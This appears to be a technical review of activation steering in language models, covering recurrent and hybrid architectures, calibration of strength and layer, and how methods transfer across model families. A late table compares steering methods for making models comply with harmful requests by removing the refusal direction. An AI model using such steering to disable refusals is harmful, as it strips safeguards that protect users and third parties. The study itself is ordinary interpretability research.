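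These results cover two prompts and one easy trait. Goedecke, who has written about the program, calls its steering "very rudimentary" and notes that a prompt could achieve the same effect. The results still show that a direction can influence a model of this kind. They don't test edits to the streams, because a change Δy at this point reaches stream i as CᵢΔy, and the entries of C need not sum to 1.

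DeepSeek-V4 is also a mixture-of-experts model, so a vector can still change which experts the router chooses. In the first few layers, steering cannot affect the choice because a fixed hash of the token's ID selects the experts.

### A recurrent state in place of attention

State-space models such as Mamba and the closely related linear-attention models still have a residual stream, so a hook that returns h + αv works as it does in Llama. They differ from Llama in how they carry information from earlier tokens to later ones.

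A transformer stores the keys and values of every earlier token in its KV cache, and later tokens attend to them individually. A recurrent layer combines all the earlier tokens in a state S of fixed size. *HydraHead* (2026) gives the simplest form of linear attention:

Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + kₜmₜᵀ

yₜ = Sₜᵀqₜ

Suppose a hook steers only token 5. In a transformer, that token's altered key and value stay in the cache without further change for the rest of the answer. In a recurrent layer, the altered key k₅ and value m₅ are added to a sum as the term k₅m₅ᵀ, and later tokens can't look that term up separately.

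Many newer designs also make the state fade. If a gate multiplies the old state by 0.95 at every token, a single edit shrinks to about 8% of its size after 50 tokens. DeltaNet, a kind of linear attention, erases more selectively. *On State Reduction in Linear Attention* (2026) gives its update, with S transposed compared with the formula above:

Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁(I − βkₜkₜᵀ) + βmₜkₜᵀ

Each key k has length 1, and β lies between 0 and 1. If an edit has changed the state by D, the next token turns D into D(I − βkkᵀ), which removes a share β of what D stores along that token's key and leaves the rest. How long the edit lasts therefore depends on the text that follows.

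A hook on the residual stream normally steers every token, renewing the effect each time. Adding D to the state at every token needs more care because the additions accumulate. With a gate of 0.95, their sum approaches D/(1 − 0.95) = 20D, and without any fading it grows without limit. A strength that suits the residual stream therefore doesn't indicate what strength suits the state. The state may also be harder to reach, since implementations often keep it in a cache object or inside a fused GPU routine instead of returning it from a module.

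### Steering experiments on recurrent models

*Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (2024) applied contrastive activation addition to Mamba and to RWKV-v5, another recurrent language model. Steering worked through either the residual stream or the state. Steering both usually had a slightly larger effect than steering one, but a smaller effect than the sum of their separate effects. The paper attributes this to the residual stream vector already changing the state, so that editing the state as well adds less. For survival instinct in Mamba, steering both had a slightly weaker effect than steering one.

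Editing both the stream and the state worked much better in *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (2026), where the goal was to make models name a chosen concept. Successes rose from 114 to 333 of 335 trials on Mamba-2, and from 130 to 621 of 621 on Nemotron. On Mamba-3, however, editing the state alone succeeded in 16 of 90 trials, and editing both succeeded in none. Naming a concept is a narrower task than shifting a general behaviour, which may explain part of the difference from the 2024 results. The Mamba-3 result is a good reason to test each edit separately before combining them.

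In *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks*, Mohan, Gupta and colleagues (2026) multiply activations instead of adding a vector. They chose layer 20 of the 130-million-parameter Mamba because an analysis of the weights suggested that information passes through a bottleneck there. They then set each of the layer's "subspaces", which seem to be single entries of the activation, to zero and measured next-token accuracy. The final intervention multiplies 435 subspaces by 5 and another 155 by 2, so what they call a bottleneck covers 590 of the activation's 768 entries, or about three-quarters.

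Mohan and colleagues report an average improvement of 8.27% over seven models and six benchmarks, with settings tuned once per model on general text. Their results for Mamba on IFEval, a test of instruction-following, are not fully consistent. They report a gain of 17.5%, but in their comparison of layers, steering at layer 20 scored 72.5%, the same as no steering. Steering at the neighbouring layers lowered the score to between 59% and 69%. The evidence that steering at the wrong layer does harm is therefore clearer than the evidence for a benefit at the right layer.

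The gains also seem to shrink as models grow. On RULER, a long-context benchmark, the average score rose by 5.8 points for the 130-million-parameter Mamba and by 1.7 points for the 2.8-billion-parameter version. The method is meant to improve general performance and has no direction for a particular concept, so it cannot replace a vector for honesty or refusal. A study that predicts which layer to steer also included Mamba and RWKV, but it did not steer them. It only read their activations with the logit lens, which passes them through the final output layer.

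### Hybrid models

A fixed-size state can't hold every detail of a long text, so many recent models combine recurrent layers with full attention. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) lists Jamba and Nemotron-H, which use Mamba layers, and Qwen3.5 and Kimi Linear, which use versions of DeltaNet. A quarter of Qwen3.5's layers use full attention, according to *What Broke & Why* (2026). The rest use Gated DeltaNet, which combines DeltaNet's selective erasing with a gate that makes the whole state fade.

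In hybrid models, the residual stream runs through both the linear-attention and the attention layers, so a vector added to it can influence both. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) found that the linear-attention layers in hybrids help build the query that a later attention layer uses to look up information. A vector added before a linear-attention layer may therefore change what the model retrieves from its context, even if the hook is far from any attention layer.

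Nemotron's 621 successes are the strongest direct evidence that steering works on a hybrid, though only for naming concepts. Herbster and colleagues steered honesty and compassion through the residual stream of Qwen3.6-27B, which is probably also a hybrid, since the Qwen3.6 models appear to keep Qwen3.5's layout. No published work seems to compare adding vectors before the attention layers with adding them before the recurrent layers of the same hybrid.

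Methods that work inside attention transfer less easily. Code that expects an attention module in every block would fail in three-quarters of Qwen3.5's layers. Query steering also has a different effect in a recurrent layer. In the simple form above, adding r to the query adds Sᵀr to the output, with no softmax to redistribute attention between tokens. DeltaNet rescales each query to length 1, so a vector added before that step also shrinks or enlarges the original query's contribution.

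Steering a single token is also less precise. Gated DeltaNet passes its inputs through a convolution over four tokens, so an edit at one token also changes the keys and values of the next three. This makes little difference when the hook steers every token, but it matters when part of the prompt should stay untouched.

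## How are the layer and the strength set for a new model?

A layer or strength that worked on one model does not reliably carry over to another. Activations differ in size between models, so the same strength α can have a small effect on one model and overwhelm another. The most effective depth also differs. Measuring the new model's activations takes a few forward passes and gives a sensible starting strength. Several methods also predict which layers will respond to steering, and they can shorten the search, though none is reliable enough to replace test runs.

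### Strength relative to the size of the activations

If the hook adds αu, where u has length 1, the relative push is α/m, where m is the mean length of the activations at that layer on ordinary text. Activations usually grow longer with depth because blocks add to the residual stream, and some models have much longer activations than others. With α = 8, the push is 40% of an activation of length 20 but 4% of one of length 200.

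To keep the relative push constant, α has to grow in proportion to m. One way to choose the constant is to ask how far an activation normally extends along a random direction. Its squared length equals the sum of its squared projections onto d perpendicular axes, so a random axis accounts for about m²/d on average. The typical projection is therefore about m/√d, and the rule uses this as the unit of strength:

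α = k·m/√d

With k = 1, steering shifts the projection by about the length of an activation's projection onto a random direction. Setting k = 10 makes the shift ten times as large. The table applies the rule to two hypothetical models.

| | Model A | Model B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hidden size d | 4,096 | 2,304 |
| √d | 64 | 48 |
| Mean activation length m | 32 | 480 |
| α for k = 1 | 0.5 | 10 |
| α for k = 10 | 5 | 100 |
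| Relative push for k = 10 | 16% | 21% |

If k = 10 suits both models, reusing model A's α of 5 on model B would shift model B's activations by only 1% of their length. Reusing model B's α of 100 on model A would add a vector three times as long as model A's activations.

The rule only sets the unit for measuring strength, and the right multiplier k still has to come from tests. Dividing by √d, where d is the hidden size, is also weakly justified, since a steering direction is not random. For a fixed k, the relative push is k/√d, so it halves when the hidden size rises from 2,048 to 8,192. There is no obvious reason why wider models should need a smaller push.

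A simpler option is to report the relative push itself, as Raj (2026) does in *How Far Can You Steer?*. Raj defines η as the length of the added vector divided by the mean length of the activations, and sets it to 0.20 in one experiment. At a hidden size of 4,096, this corresponds to k = 12.8. Adding the same vector after each of 13 consecutive blocks with k = 1 gives about the same total push, provided m hardly changes. A value of k chosen for steering many layers is therefore far too small for steering one.

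This code measures m one text at a time, which avoids padding, and sets α:

```python
def mean_length(L, texts):
    lengths = []
    def hook(module, inputs, output):
        h = output[0] if isinstance(output, tuple) else output
        lengths.append(h[0, 1:].float().norm(dim=-1))   # skip the first token
    handle = blocks[L].register_forward_hook(hook)
    for text in texts:
        model(**tokenize(text))
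    handle.remove()
    return torch.cat(lengths).mean()

u = v / v.norm()
alpha = k * mean_length(L, texts) / d ** 0.5
```

It skips the first token because that token's activation can be enormous. If 99 tokens have activations of length 30 and the first has one of length 3,000, including the first token raises m from 30 to about 60 and so roughly doubles α.

If v keeps its original length, the same α can produce very different pushes even within one model. Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, lists difference-of-means vectors for Gemma-2-2B with lengths from 2.4 to 149, so at α = 1 the push for one concept can be about 60 times as long as for another. Longer vectors also tended to change the model's predictions on unrelated prompts more, with a rank correlation of 0.96 across 27 concepts. Raj found a similar correlation, 0.82 over four models, between η and the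 loss of accuracy in predicting ordinary text.

However, the effect of a given relative strength varies with depth. With η fixed at 0.20, Raj steered with the vector for one behaviour and measured the effect on others. The average effect was about 0.036 at 42% of the model's depth and between 0.006 and 0.016 at the six other depths tested. Normalising the strength makes layers easier to compare, but the user still has to find the right layer.

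### Strength for SAE features

Sparse autoencoders need a different unit, because the size of their feature activations depends on the autoencoder as well as the model. Joshi, Cintas and Speakman (2026), in *Calibrating Lightweight Sparse Autoencoder Feature Steering*, steer text towards a topic by adding αsᵢ to the activation of each feature i. The score sᵢ runs from 0 to 1, and is highest for features that respond much more to texts on the topic than to general text. To set α for a new model, they scale a strength that worked on a reference model:

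α_new = α_ref × z_new / z_ref

Here z is the mean size of the nonzero feature activations on general text. The reference model is GPT-2, with α = 5 and z = 1.79. In Gemma-3-1B, the nonzero activations average about 280, roughly 160 times as large as in GPT-2 or Pythia-70M. Steering Gemma-3-1B toward finance with α = 5 therefore had no visible effect, and the continuation remained a story about driving to a funeral. With α = 500, the model wrote about companies, agreements and profits.

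Joshi and colleagues compared the formula with a grid search, which generates text at many strengths and keeps the best. They measured the gain as the increase in similarity between the output and medical texts.

| Model | Best α in the grid search | α from the formula | Gain with the best α | Gain with the formula |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 | 5 | 5.0 | 0.241 | 0.224 |
| Pythia-70M | 5 | 5.0 | 0.210 | 0.210 |
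| Gemma-3-1B | 500 | 792 | 0.239 | 0.232 |
| Gemma-2 2B | 30 | 17.6 | 0.207 | 0.206 |

The formula reportedly recovers 93–99% of the gain from the grid search. The 93% comes from GPT-2, which can't test the formula because it is the reference model. The formula and the grid search both use α = 5 there, so the difference between their results must have another cause, such as random sampling. Pythia is also a weak test, because its calibrated strength is 5 as well.

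The two Gemma models are more informative. The formula's α was 58% above the best value in one and 41% below it in the other, yet it kept at least 97% of the gain in both. The useful range seems wide, so getting the order of magnitude right may be enough. But larger errors matter. An α of 50 did almost nothing in Gemma-3-1B, and an α of 100 on the legal topic made Gemma-2 2B's output less similar to legal text than without steering.

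The similarity score probably favours strengths that are too high for practical use, because words from the right topic raise the score even when the text is poor. The paper counts steering GPT-2 towards finance as a success, although only 7.8% of the two-word sequences in the output were distinct.

### Strength can change what a vector does

The strength α can change which behaviour a vector produces, as well as how strongly that behaviour appears. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single vector that steers for four different tasks, each at a different strength. One of the tasks is writing with negative sentiment. In a second experiment, two vectors each steered for their own task, but their sum steered for an unrelated third task.

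Hewitt trained these vectors by gradient descent to produce exactly this result. The experiment therefore shows that a model can respond to one direction in several ways, but not how often this happens with an ordinary difference of means. Hewitt argues that differences of means are no more natural than trained vectors, and challenges anyone who disagrees to define "natural" in a way that excludes the counterexamples. But Hewitt also accepts that some directions may have truly linear effects.

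There is weaker evidence that ordinary vectors, too, may not always act like a volume control. Raj had a judge model score free-text answers for hallucination on a scale from 0 to 4. The average was 1.86 without steering and about 2.08 with steering, whether the vector was added or subtracted. It is therefore safer to test the exact strength and sign intended for use than to extrapolate from a weaker setting.

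### Predicting the layer with the logit lens

The logit lens passes an intermediate activation directly through the model's final norm and unembedding matrix, skipping the remaining blocks. Billa scores each layer by how often this gives the right next token, such as "France" after "Paris is the capital of". The method needs no training and no steering runs.

To test whether the score predicts the effect of steering, Billa built a vector for one answer at every layer. Each vector was the mean activation on prompts with that answer minus the mean on prompts with other answers. Billa then added the vector to the activations on the other prompts and measured how much more likely the chosen answer became. The experiment covered arithmetic, geography and sequences such as the days of the week, on Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. In the 12 combinations of task and model, the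 correlation across layers between score and effect ranged from 0.66 to 0.93. The scores stayed at zero for roughly the first 70–80% of the depth and then rose sharply, so choosing a layer by its score means choosing a late one.

A plausible explanation is that the logit lens shows how well a layer's activations line up with the unembedding, and hence where a vector's direct effect on the output is likely to be strong. A trained probe doesn't show this. In Gemma-2-2B, probes classified the answers with over 93% accuracy at every layer, including early layers where steering had no effect.

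Some of the correlation arises because both the score and the steering effect increase with depth. When Billa controlled for layer number, the pooled correlation over five tasks in Gemma-2-2B fell to 0.51, still clearly above zero. In the same model, always steering at the second-to-last layer achieved between 79% and 100% of the best possible effect on each task. Choosing the layer with the logit lens achieved at least 99.6%, provided the final layer was excluded. Most of the benefit on these tasks therefore came from steering at a late layer, and the logit lens added a smaller improvement.

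The method may be more useful for deciding whether a concept is worth steering at all. In five models, a concept's highest score at any layer correlated at 0.86 to 0.91 with its largest steering effect, across concepts with two possible answers, such as Europe or Asia. Billa suggests not expecting much from a difference of means if the score stays below 5% at every layer, and considers steering viable above 10%. Part of the correlation comes from concepts with a score near zero and no steering effect. Among concepts above 10%, the correlation fell to about 0.5 in Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-2.8B but stayed above 0.8 in the larger models.

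These tests all used single-token answers. Most traits have no such token, so the method doesn't apply to them without changes.

### Predicting the layer from the examples

TopoSteer (Nguyen, Gutiérrez-del-Pozo and colleagues, *TOPOSTEER*, 2026) works for traits because it uses only the contrastive pairs. It standardises every entry of the activations, subtracts the negative activation from the positive one in each pair, and treats each difference as a point in space. A layer's score is the total length of the minimum spanning tree, which is the shortest network of straight links that connects all the points. The method selects the layer with the highest score.

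The toy pairs from the first section have the differences (2, −1, 1) and (2, −1, −1), which are 2 apart, so without standardisation the score would be 2. If the third entries were 3 and −3, the steering vector would stay the same but the score would rise to 6. TopoSteer therefore favours layers where the examples vary more around their mean.

This preference is surprising because *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) found that steering works better when the differences between positive and negative activations point in similar directions, and when the two sets of activations are better separated. That paper compared datasets, while TopoSteer compares layers for one dataset, so the two claims don't strictly contradict each other. Still, they make it hard to say which properties a good layer should have.

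TopoSteer's results are inconclusive. Nguyen and colleagues compared it with LayerNavigator, an earlier method that favours layers where the classes are well separated and the differences agree in direction. They tested six personality traits on five models, steering one, two or three layers at a time. The standard version of TopoSteer did better than LayerNavigator in seven of the 15 comparisons of averages, worse in seven and equally well in one. A variant that first scales every difference to length 1 did better in 10, worse in four and equally well in one.

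The gains were by far the largest on Qwen2.5-3B. With three steered layers, the variant raised the average probability of the desired answer to 79.7%, compared with 66.2% for LayerNavigator and 61.6% for random layers. On Qwen2.5-7B, all the methods, including random choice, were within about one percentage point of each other.

### Choosing layers for each input

The best layer can also depend on the prompt. In *Deployable Per-Instance Multi-Layer Activation Steering for Large Language Models*, Nelwan and Wicaksono (2026) tested six traits with yes-or-no questions on two 32-layer models. For each prompt, they tried all 4,960 sets of three layers and kept the set that most raised the probability of the correct answer.

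Most of the effective layers were in a narrow band in the middle of the model, but the best layers within that band varied from prompt to prompt. Steering at a prompt's own best layers worked better than steering at another prompt's, for every trait and both models.

This search needs the correct answer, so it cannot run on new prompts. Nelwan and Wicaksono therefore trained a small network to rank the layers from an embedding of the prompt. A separate classifier predicts whether the desired answer is "yes" or "no", and a stopping rule uses that prediction to decide how many layers to steer. On prompts where the model had room to improve, steering three layers chosen by the learned ranking achieved 93% of the full search's gain on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and 65% on Aya-Expanse-8B.

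On Nguyen and colleagues' five models, this method averaged 81.3% and took 15.9 minutes, while standard TopoSteer averaged 78.9% and took 8.4 minutes. But on Qwen2.5-3B the method averaged only 68.6%, while the TopoSteer variant that ignores length averaged 76.4%. The parts it adds to TopoSteer also depend on yes-or-no questions, because free text has no single correct token whose probability could guide the choice.

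Steering more layers also increases the total push. Nelwan and Wicaksono counted cases where steering raised the perplexity of the model's written explanation by more than 100. Nearly all involved one trait on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, where the number of cases rose from 30 with three steered layers to 261 with four and 624 with five. A user who steers more layers should therefore lower α at each layer.

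### Middle layers or late layers?

Billa's results support steering at late layers, while those of Nelwan and Wicaksono support middle layers. Differences between models cannot explain most of this disagreement, because Billa and Raj studied versions of the same three models and still arrived at different depths. Billa's layers in the table are those with the highest logit-lens scores on five tasks, and Raj's are those where steering most affected seven behaviours, including sycophancy and refusal.

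| Model | Number of layers | Best layers for single-word answers (Billa) | Best layers for behaviours (Raj) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 25–31 | 12–16 |
| Mistral 7B | 32 | 25–31 | 13–15 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 28 | 25–26 | 17–19 |

The choice of layer depends somewhat on the model. The layers for Qwen2.5 lie at 63–70% of its depth, compared with 39–52% for Llama 3.1 and Mistral. But in every model, the gap between the two kinds of task is larger than this difference between models.

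The two researchers' tests differ in whether the desired token stays the same. Both measured single tokens, so that measure does not by itself favour late layers. A vector for Paris should make "Paris" more likely after every prompt, and it can do so directly through the unembedding. In Raj's questions, the token that matches the behaviour varies, so a constant push towards one answer would help on some questions and hurt on others. Later blocks have to combine the vector with the content of the question, and they can do this only if enough of them remain after the hook.

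Billa's demonstrations fit this explanation. A vector from London to Paris worked at layer 22 of 26 in Gemma-2-2B, where the model placed Big Ben in "the heart of Paris", but had no effect at layer 13. In OLMo-2-1B-Instruct, which has 16 layers, a London-to-Paris vector worked at layer 13 but not at layer 8. Steering refusal in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which also has 16 layers, worked well at the tested layers from 8 to 15.

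However, a middle layer that fails for one method may work for another. Joshi and colleagues used SAE features to steer topics at layer 13 of Gemma-2-2B, the same layer where the Paris vector failed. Steering toward a topic differs from steering toward a name, but Billa also expects SAE features to capture middle-layer information that a difference of means misses.

The results for Qwen2.5-3B seem to contradict the general pattern. For conscientiousness, TopoSteer's variant chose layers 33–35, the last three in the model, and reached 84.9%, while LayerNavigator chose layers 21–23 and reached 51.6%. The trait may be best steered in late layers, but the yes-or-no metric allows another explanation. "Yes" is the desired answer in half of the example pairs. A vector added after the last block can only shift the balance between "yes" and "no" in the same direction for every question, so it can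 correct a model that says "yes" too often but cannot identify the conscientious answer. A model that always gave the same answer to a balanced set of questions would score 50%, close to LayerNavigator's result. Free-text answers would help distinguish the two explanations.

The task seems to explain most of the conflict, and the model a smaller part. The evidence is indirect, since none of these studies steered both a name and a trait in one model with the same method and metric. For a trait, the best layer is probably near the middle, or somewhat later in Qwen models. For a particular word, the last quarter of the layers is a better place to start. The search should still cover every layer, because Turner and colleagues' wedding vector worked best at layer 6 of 48.

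### A calibration procedure

Raj gives a procedure that needs no layer predictor and keeps the data for choosing the settings separate from the data for testing them. Adapted to one new behaviour, it has seven steps:

1. Divide the contrastive pairs into three sets, one for building vectors, one for choosing settings and one for the final test. Raj used 900, 300 and 300 pairs for sycophancy.
2. Build a difference-of-means vector at every layer from the first set.
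3. Steer each layer in turn at α = +1 and α = −1, using the second set. Find the layer with the largest difference between the two in the probability of the target behaviour.
4. Take the nine layers centred on that one, and test each at α = −2, −1.5, −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2. Choose the layer where the best increase and the best decrease in the behaviour add up to the most.
5. At this layer, measure the same nine strengths on benchmarks for abilities that steering should not harm. Raj used MMLU, ARC-Challenge (science questions) and HellaSwag (choosing the most plausible continuation of a text).
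6. Set a limit on the loss of accuracy, such as 3 percentage points. Discard any strength for which the 95% confidence interval on any benchmark includes a larger loss. For each direction, keep the remaining strength with the largest behavioural effect.
7. Fix the settings, then test them on the third set of pairs and on new benchmark questions. If they fail, report the failure instead of choosing again on the same test data.

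Raj rescales the vectors for different behaviours to the same length within a layer, but that length changes from layer to layer, so α = 1 can be a stronger push at some layers than at others. The first scan can therefore favour a layer just because its vectors are long compared with its activations. A user can avoid this by scaling each vector so that α = 1 gives the same push relative to the activations at every layer.

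The scan needs more runs for a model with more layers, but the later steps do not. In the table, a run is one setting measured on one complete dataset. The second row leaves out the 18 runs at α = ±1 that the first scan already covered.

| Runs for one behaviour | 32 layers | 80 layers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All layers at α = ±1 | 64 | 160 |
| Nine layers at the other six nonzero strengths | 54 | 54 |
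| Unsteered model | 1 | 1 |
| Total for choosing the layer | 119 | 215 |
| Nine strengths on three benchmarks | 27 | 27 |
| Final test of two settings and the unsteered model | 12 | 12 |
| Total | 158 | 254 |

Testing every layer at all nine strengths would take 257 runs for a 32-layer model and 641 for an 80-layer model, not counting benchmarks. The procedure avoids more than half of these runs in the smaller model and about two-thirds in the larger one.

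The number of runs can be a poor guide to the computation needed, because the benchmarks are larger than the behavioural datasets. With 300 questions per run, choosing the layer takes about 36,000 forward passes for a model with 32 layers and 65,000 for one with 80. The three benchmarks contain 4,418 questions, and HellaSwag needs a pass for each of its four endings, so testing nine strengths takes about 80,000 passes. Users with little computing time can save the most by using smaller benchmarks in step 5, though this widens the confidence intervals. They can also store the unsteered activations and start each scan run at the steered layer, which roughly halves the computation for the scan.

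Raj tested only models with 28 or 32 layers, so the figures for 80 layers are an extrapolation. A nine-layer window covers 28% of a 32-layer model but only 11% of an 80-layer one, so the search depends more on the first scan in the larger model. A 23-layer window would cover about the same share of the larger model as nine layers do of the smaller one, and would raise the number of runs needed to choose the layer from 215 to 299. Herbster and colleagues tried every layer of Llama-3.3-70B, so a full sweep is also possible at this size.

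### Behaviour against capability

Raj applied the procedure to four models, seven behaviours and both steering directions, which gives 56 cases. The behavioural effects were almost the same on new data, with an average change in probability of 0.125 on the data used to choose the settings and 0.124 on the test data. Random vectors of the same length had an average effect of only 0.001, so length alone cannot explain the result.

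Protecting capabilities was harder. A setting passed the final test if it still changed the behaviour and stayed within the limit on every benchmark.

| Allowed loss of accuracy | Cases with a usable strength | Passed the final test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 point | 24 of 56 | 9 of 24 (37.5%) |
| 3 points | 55 of 56 | 40 of 55 (72.7%) |
| 5 points | 56 of 56 | 43 of 56 (76.8%) |

Raj acknowledges that the poor result with the 1-point limit is partly due to the size of the benchmarks. Suppose steering changes whether 5% of 1,500 answers are right, with equal numbers of gains and losses. Accuracy stays the same, but the 95% confidence interval extends just over 1 point in each direction, so the setting still fails. A limit of 3 points seems more practical at this sample size, while a limit of 5 points allows more damage and lets few more settings pass.

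Even with the 3-point limit on these benchmarks, accuracy on GSM8K's maths problems fell by an average of 10.2 points, and perplexity on Wikipedia text rose by 6.6%. The maths test had only 64 questions, and the loss was statistically clear in just 14 of the 56 cases, but the average is large enough to be a concern. The three protected benchmarks are multiple-choice, whereas GSM8K requires the model to write out a solution, where errors can accumulate. *A Sober Look at Steering Vectors for LLMs* recommends measuring perplexity on high-quality text and running small versions of common benchmarks. Adding a short generation task to step 5 would check for the kind of loss seen on GSM8K.

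The behaviour itself also needs to be tested in free text. Raj generated answers with the settings from the 3-point limit, using 24 prompts for each of three behaviours, and a judge model scored the answers from 0 to 4.

| Behaviour | Vector subtracted | No steering | Vector added |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Hallucination | about 2.08 | 1.86 | about 2.08 |

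Sycophancy was the only behavior that increased when steered up and decreased when steered down. Some steered answers from Llama 3.1 also did not finish within the 4,096-token limit, a problem that a multiple-choice test cannot detect. If a vector is meant for conversation, the final test should include a few dozen complete answers at the chosen layer and strength, alongside unsteered answers to the same prompts.

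## Does a method that works on one family work on another?

A method that works on one model family often fails on another, even after tuning. Tuning can fix a vector that was too weak or applied at the wrong layer, but some combinations of method, model and behaviour have failed at every setting researchers tried. The broadest evidence comes from *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025), which tested DoLa, function vectors and task vectors on up to 36 models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. The models came from 14 families, counting each Llama generation as a separate family. The original papers had tried each method on only a handful of models. None of the three methods uses a difference of means, as ordinary steering vectors do, so the evidence on ordinary steering vectors comes from smaller studies.

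### DoLa beyond Llama 1

DoLa tries to make answers more factual by comparing a model's predictions at two depths. It adds no vector and leaves the activations alone. The method applies the logit lens to a set of earlier layers and picks the one whose predictions differ most from the final ones. Each token x then gets a new score:

score(x) = log(q_final(x) / q_early(x))

Here q_final and q_early are the token's probabilities at the final layer and the chosen earlier layer. A softmax turns the scores back into probabilities. Tokens that are unlikely at the final layer, typically those less than a tenth as likely as the top token, get a probability of zero.

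DoLa is based on the idea that factual knowledge enters in the later layers, so a true answer should gain more probability between an earlier layer and the final one than a merely plausible answer does. Suppose a model is asked for the capital of Australia. At the final layer, "Sydney" has a probability of 0.50 and "Canberra" 0.40, and every other token falls below the cutoff. At the earlier layer, they had 0.40 and 0.10. The ratios of final to earlier probability are 1.25 and 4, so DoLa raises Canberra to 76% and the model answers correctly. But if both had a probability of 0.001 at the earlier layer, the ratios would be 500 and 400. Sydney would still be 1.25 times as likely as Canberra, so DoLa would not change the answer.

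Da Silva and colleagues found something close to the second case on TruthfulQA. The probabilities of true and false answers both stayed low for most of the network, then rose sharply at the same layer. Billa's logit-lens scores also rose only late in the network.

The original DoLa paper reported results only for Llama 1. Da Silva and colleagues ran DoLa on ten models, trying four groups of candidate layers and then six cutoffs for each. The table gives the percentages without DoLa and with DoLa at its best setting. MC1 is the share of questions on which the true answer was the most probable candidate, and MC2 is the share of probability assigned to true answers. FACTOR tests whether a model prefers the correct continuation of a news text.

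| Model | TruthfulQA MC1 | TruthfulQA MC2 | FACTOR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 1 7B | 26 → 32 | 41 → 52 | 58 → 63 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 23 → 26 | 37 → 52 | 51 → 48 |
| Llama 2 7B | 29 → 29 | 43 → 44 | 72 → 73 |
| Llama 3 8B | 32 → 32 | 49 → 49 | 76 → 76 |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 32 → 32 | 48 → 48 | 76 → 76 |
| OLMo 7B | 25 → 25 | 40 → 40 | 67 → 67 |
| Qwen2 7B | 39 → 37 | 58 → 51 | 69 → 68 |
| Llama 2 70B | 37 → 34 | 54 → 54 | 83 → 82 |
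| Llama 3 70B | 35 → 35 | 56 → 56 | 85 → 86 |
| Qwen2 72B | 44 → 39 | 63 → 46 | 82 → 82 |

With DoLa, only Llama 1 improved clearly on both TruthfulQA and FACTOR. Pythia gained on TruthfulQA but lost three points on FACTOR, and no other model gained more than a point on either test. The comparison favors DoLa because it uses the setting with the best test score for each model.

Even the Llama 1 result was smaller than first reported. The original evaluation skipped the softmax and summed raw scores over the tokens of each answer, which can favour or penalise long answers. With the softmax, the gain on MC2 fell from 23 points to 11.

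### Function and task vectors after a full search

Function vectors and task vectors are both meant to replace the worked examples in a prompt. The function vector method adds the summed outputs of selected attention heads, and the task vector method overwrites an activation. Da Silva and colleagues tested both on 11 word-pair tasks, including antonyms, past tenses, capital cities, and translation between English and four other languages. They compared the steered model, with no examples in the prompt, to the same model with five.

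They tried every layer for both methods. For function vectors, they also tried eight head counts, from 2 to 1,024, and eight strengths, from 0.5 to 64. The default setting used a strength of 1 and two head counts. The table shows the share of model–task combinations whose accuracy exceeded a given fraction of five-example accuracy.

| | Over 50% | Over 75% | Over 90% | Over 100% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
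| Function vectors, default settings | 47% | 37% | 20% | 12% |
| Function vectors, after the search | 76% | 68% | 52% | 28% |
| Task vectors | 69% | 54% | 35% | 16% |

Poor tuning explains some of the failures, but not all. At the 90% level, 80% of combinations fell short with the default settings and 48% still fell short after the search, so the search fixed about two in five failures. Roughly a quarter of combinations didn't reach even half of five-example accuracy at any setting.

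Actual performance is probably somewhat worse than these results suggest. In a model with 32 layers, the full search covers up to 2,048 settings and scores each on 50 word pairs. The best of so many noisy scores will tend to overstate how well that setting would work on new words. This also makes function vectors look better relative to task vectors than they are, because the search for task vectors varied only the layer.

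Some of the failures contradict the theory behind the method. Function vectors are based on the assumption that a few attention heads carry a task. In Mistral 7B v0.3, the vector for capital cities had no effect until it included 128 heads, and it kept improving up to 512, half of the model's heads. Translation into English worked with few heads in many models, while translation out of English usually needed 64 or more. A user who copies the number of heads from the original experiments on GPT-J may therefore wrongly conclude that a model does not respond to steering, when the vector leaves out most of the relevant heads.

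### Differences of means on three small models

A vector for "translate into French" differs from a vector for honesty or refusal, so these failures don't show that a difference of means is equally fragile. But Tan and colleagues examined contrastive activation addition in an earlier study, from 2024, and Da Silva and colleagues cite their finding that some concepts were unsteerable.

Siu and colleagues made a more detailed comparison, running their five methods on Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. They chose the layer separately for each model, from between 25% and 80% of its depth. The table gives the ratio of intended effect to side effects for making the model comply with harmful requests and for reducing hallucination. A negative ratio means the target behaviour moved the wrong way. ACE (affine concept editing) removes a difference-of-means direction, as DIM does, and then adds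 a fixed offset.

| Method | Harmful, Gemma | Harmful, Llama | Harmful, Qwen | Hallucination, Gemma | Hallucination, Llama | Hallucination, Qwen |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ACE | 5.96 | 7.72 | 9.40 | −0.96 | 0.32 | 1.16 |
| DIM | No value | 6.50 | 4.48 | −0.66 | 0.31 | 0.49 |
| CAA | 0.00 | 0.87 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.77 | 0.23 |
| PCA | −0.25 | 0.53 | 0.19 | −0.79 | 1.71 | 0.57 |
| LAT | −0.73 | −0.28 | 0.30 | −0.31 | 0.19 | 0.89 |

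For harmful requests, the methods rank similarly on all three models. ACE comes first on each, and methods that add a vector come far behind those that remove a direction. For hallucination, the best method differs for each model. PCA works best on Llama but makes Gemma worse. For bias, LAT has the highest ratio on Gemma and Qwen but the lowest on Llama.

One reason may be that refusal is unusually uniform. Developers train nearly all chat models to refuse similar requests in similar words, whereas models can make things up in many ways and may represent those ways differently. If so, refusal is a poor test of portability, because success with refusal is weak evidence about other traits.

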